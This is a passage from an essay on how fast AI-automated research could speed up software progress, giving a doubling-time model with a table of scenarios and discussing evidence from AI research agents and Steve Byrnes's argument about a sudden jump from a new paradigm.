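Rate of improvement = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

A is the software's efficiency, and k is a constant. λ describes how much faster discoveries come when research effort increases, and β describes how much harder they become as the software improves. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress speeds up. If it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

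Suppose the first doubling takes a year and λ is 1, which means that twice the effort produces discoveries twice as fast. The model then gives these results:

| λ/β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 3.6 years | 20.6 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6.3 years |

The 0.83 is an estimate from computer chess with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. Estimates for several other kinds of software were mostly above 1, but too uncertain to be conclusive. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic, and the growth in the number of chips, which makes it too pessimistic.

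Even in the fastest case, no single step breaks the trend. Shah and colleagues expect progress from this kind of feedback to look continuous when plotted against the amount of research AI contributes, though it could look like a large jump when plotted against time. A government that needs two years to pass a law would have too little time to respond whether AI had improved in one leap or in twenty quick steps.

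So far AI is better at carrying out research than at finding new directions for it. OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks, but people still choose the priorities. Neither model that Owen and Bye tested could invent a training technique nearly as good as one that people had published. These results suggest that automated research would first produce many small improvements, which would make progress faster and, if anything, smoother.

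A commenter on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* explains why that might not last. Models that become superhuman at trial and error would be so at only one style of research, in which extra intelligence brings steeply declining returns. If models instead learned to recognise a dead end and switch to a more promising approach, the commenter expects progress to be dramatically faster. So far, AI has found approaches that experts had missed mainly where a computer can check each step, and a computer can't check a new learning method that way.

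Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new paradigm, but says it would hardly matter to his argument if they did, because the jump would come after the discovery. This holds only if perfecting the new method takes as little effort and as few resources as he believes. Otherwise, the models that found it would also have to spend months or years making it work, and their developers could watch it improve. The public could still see a sudden jump if the company kept the early versions private and released only the finished system.
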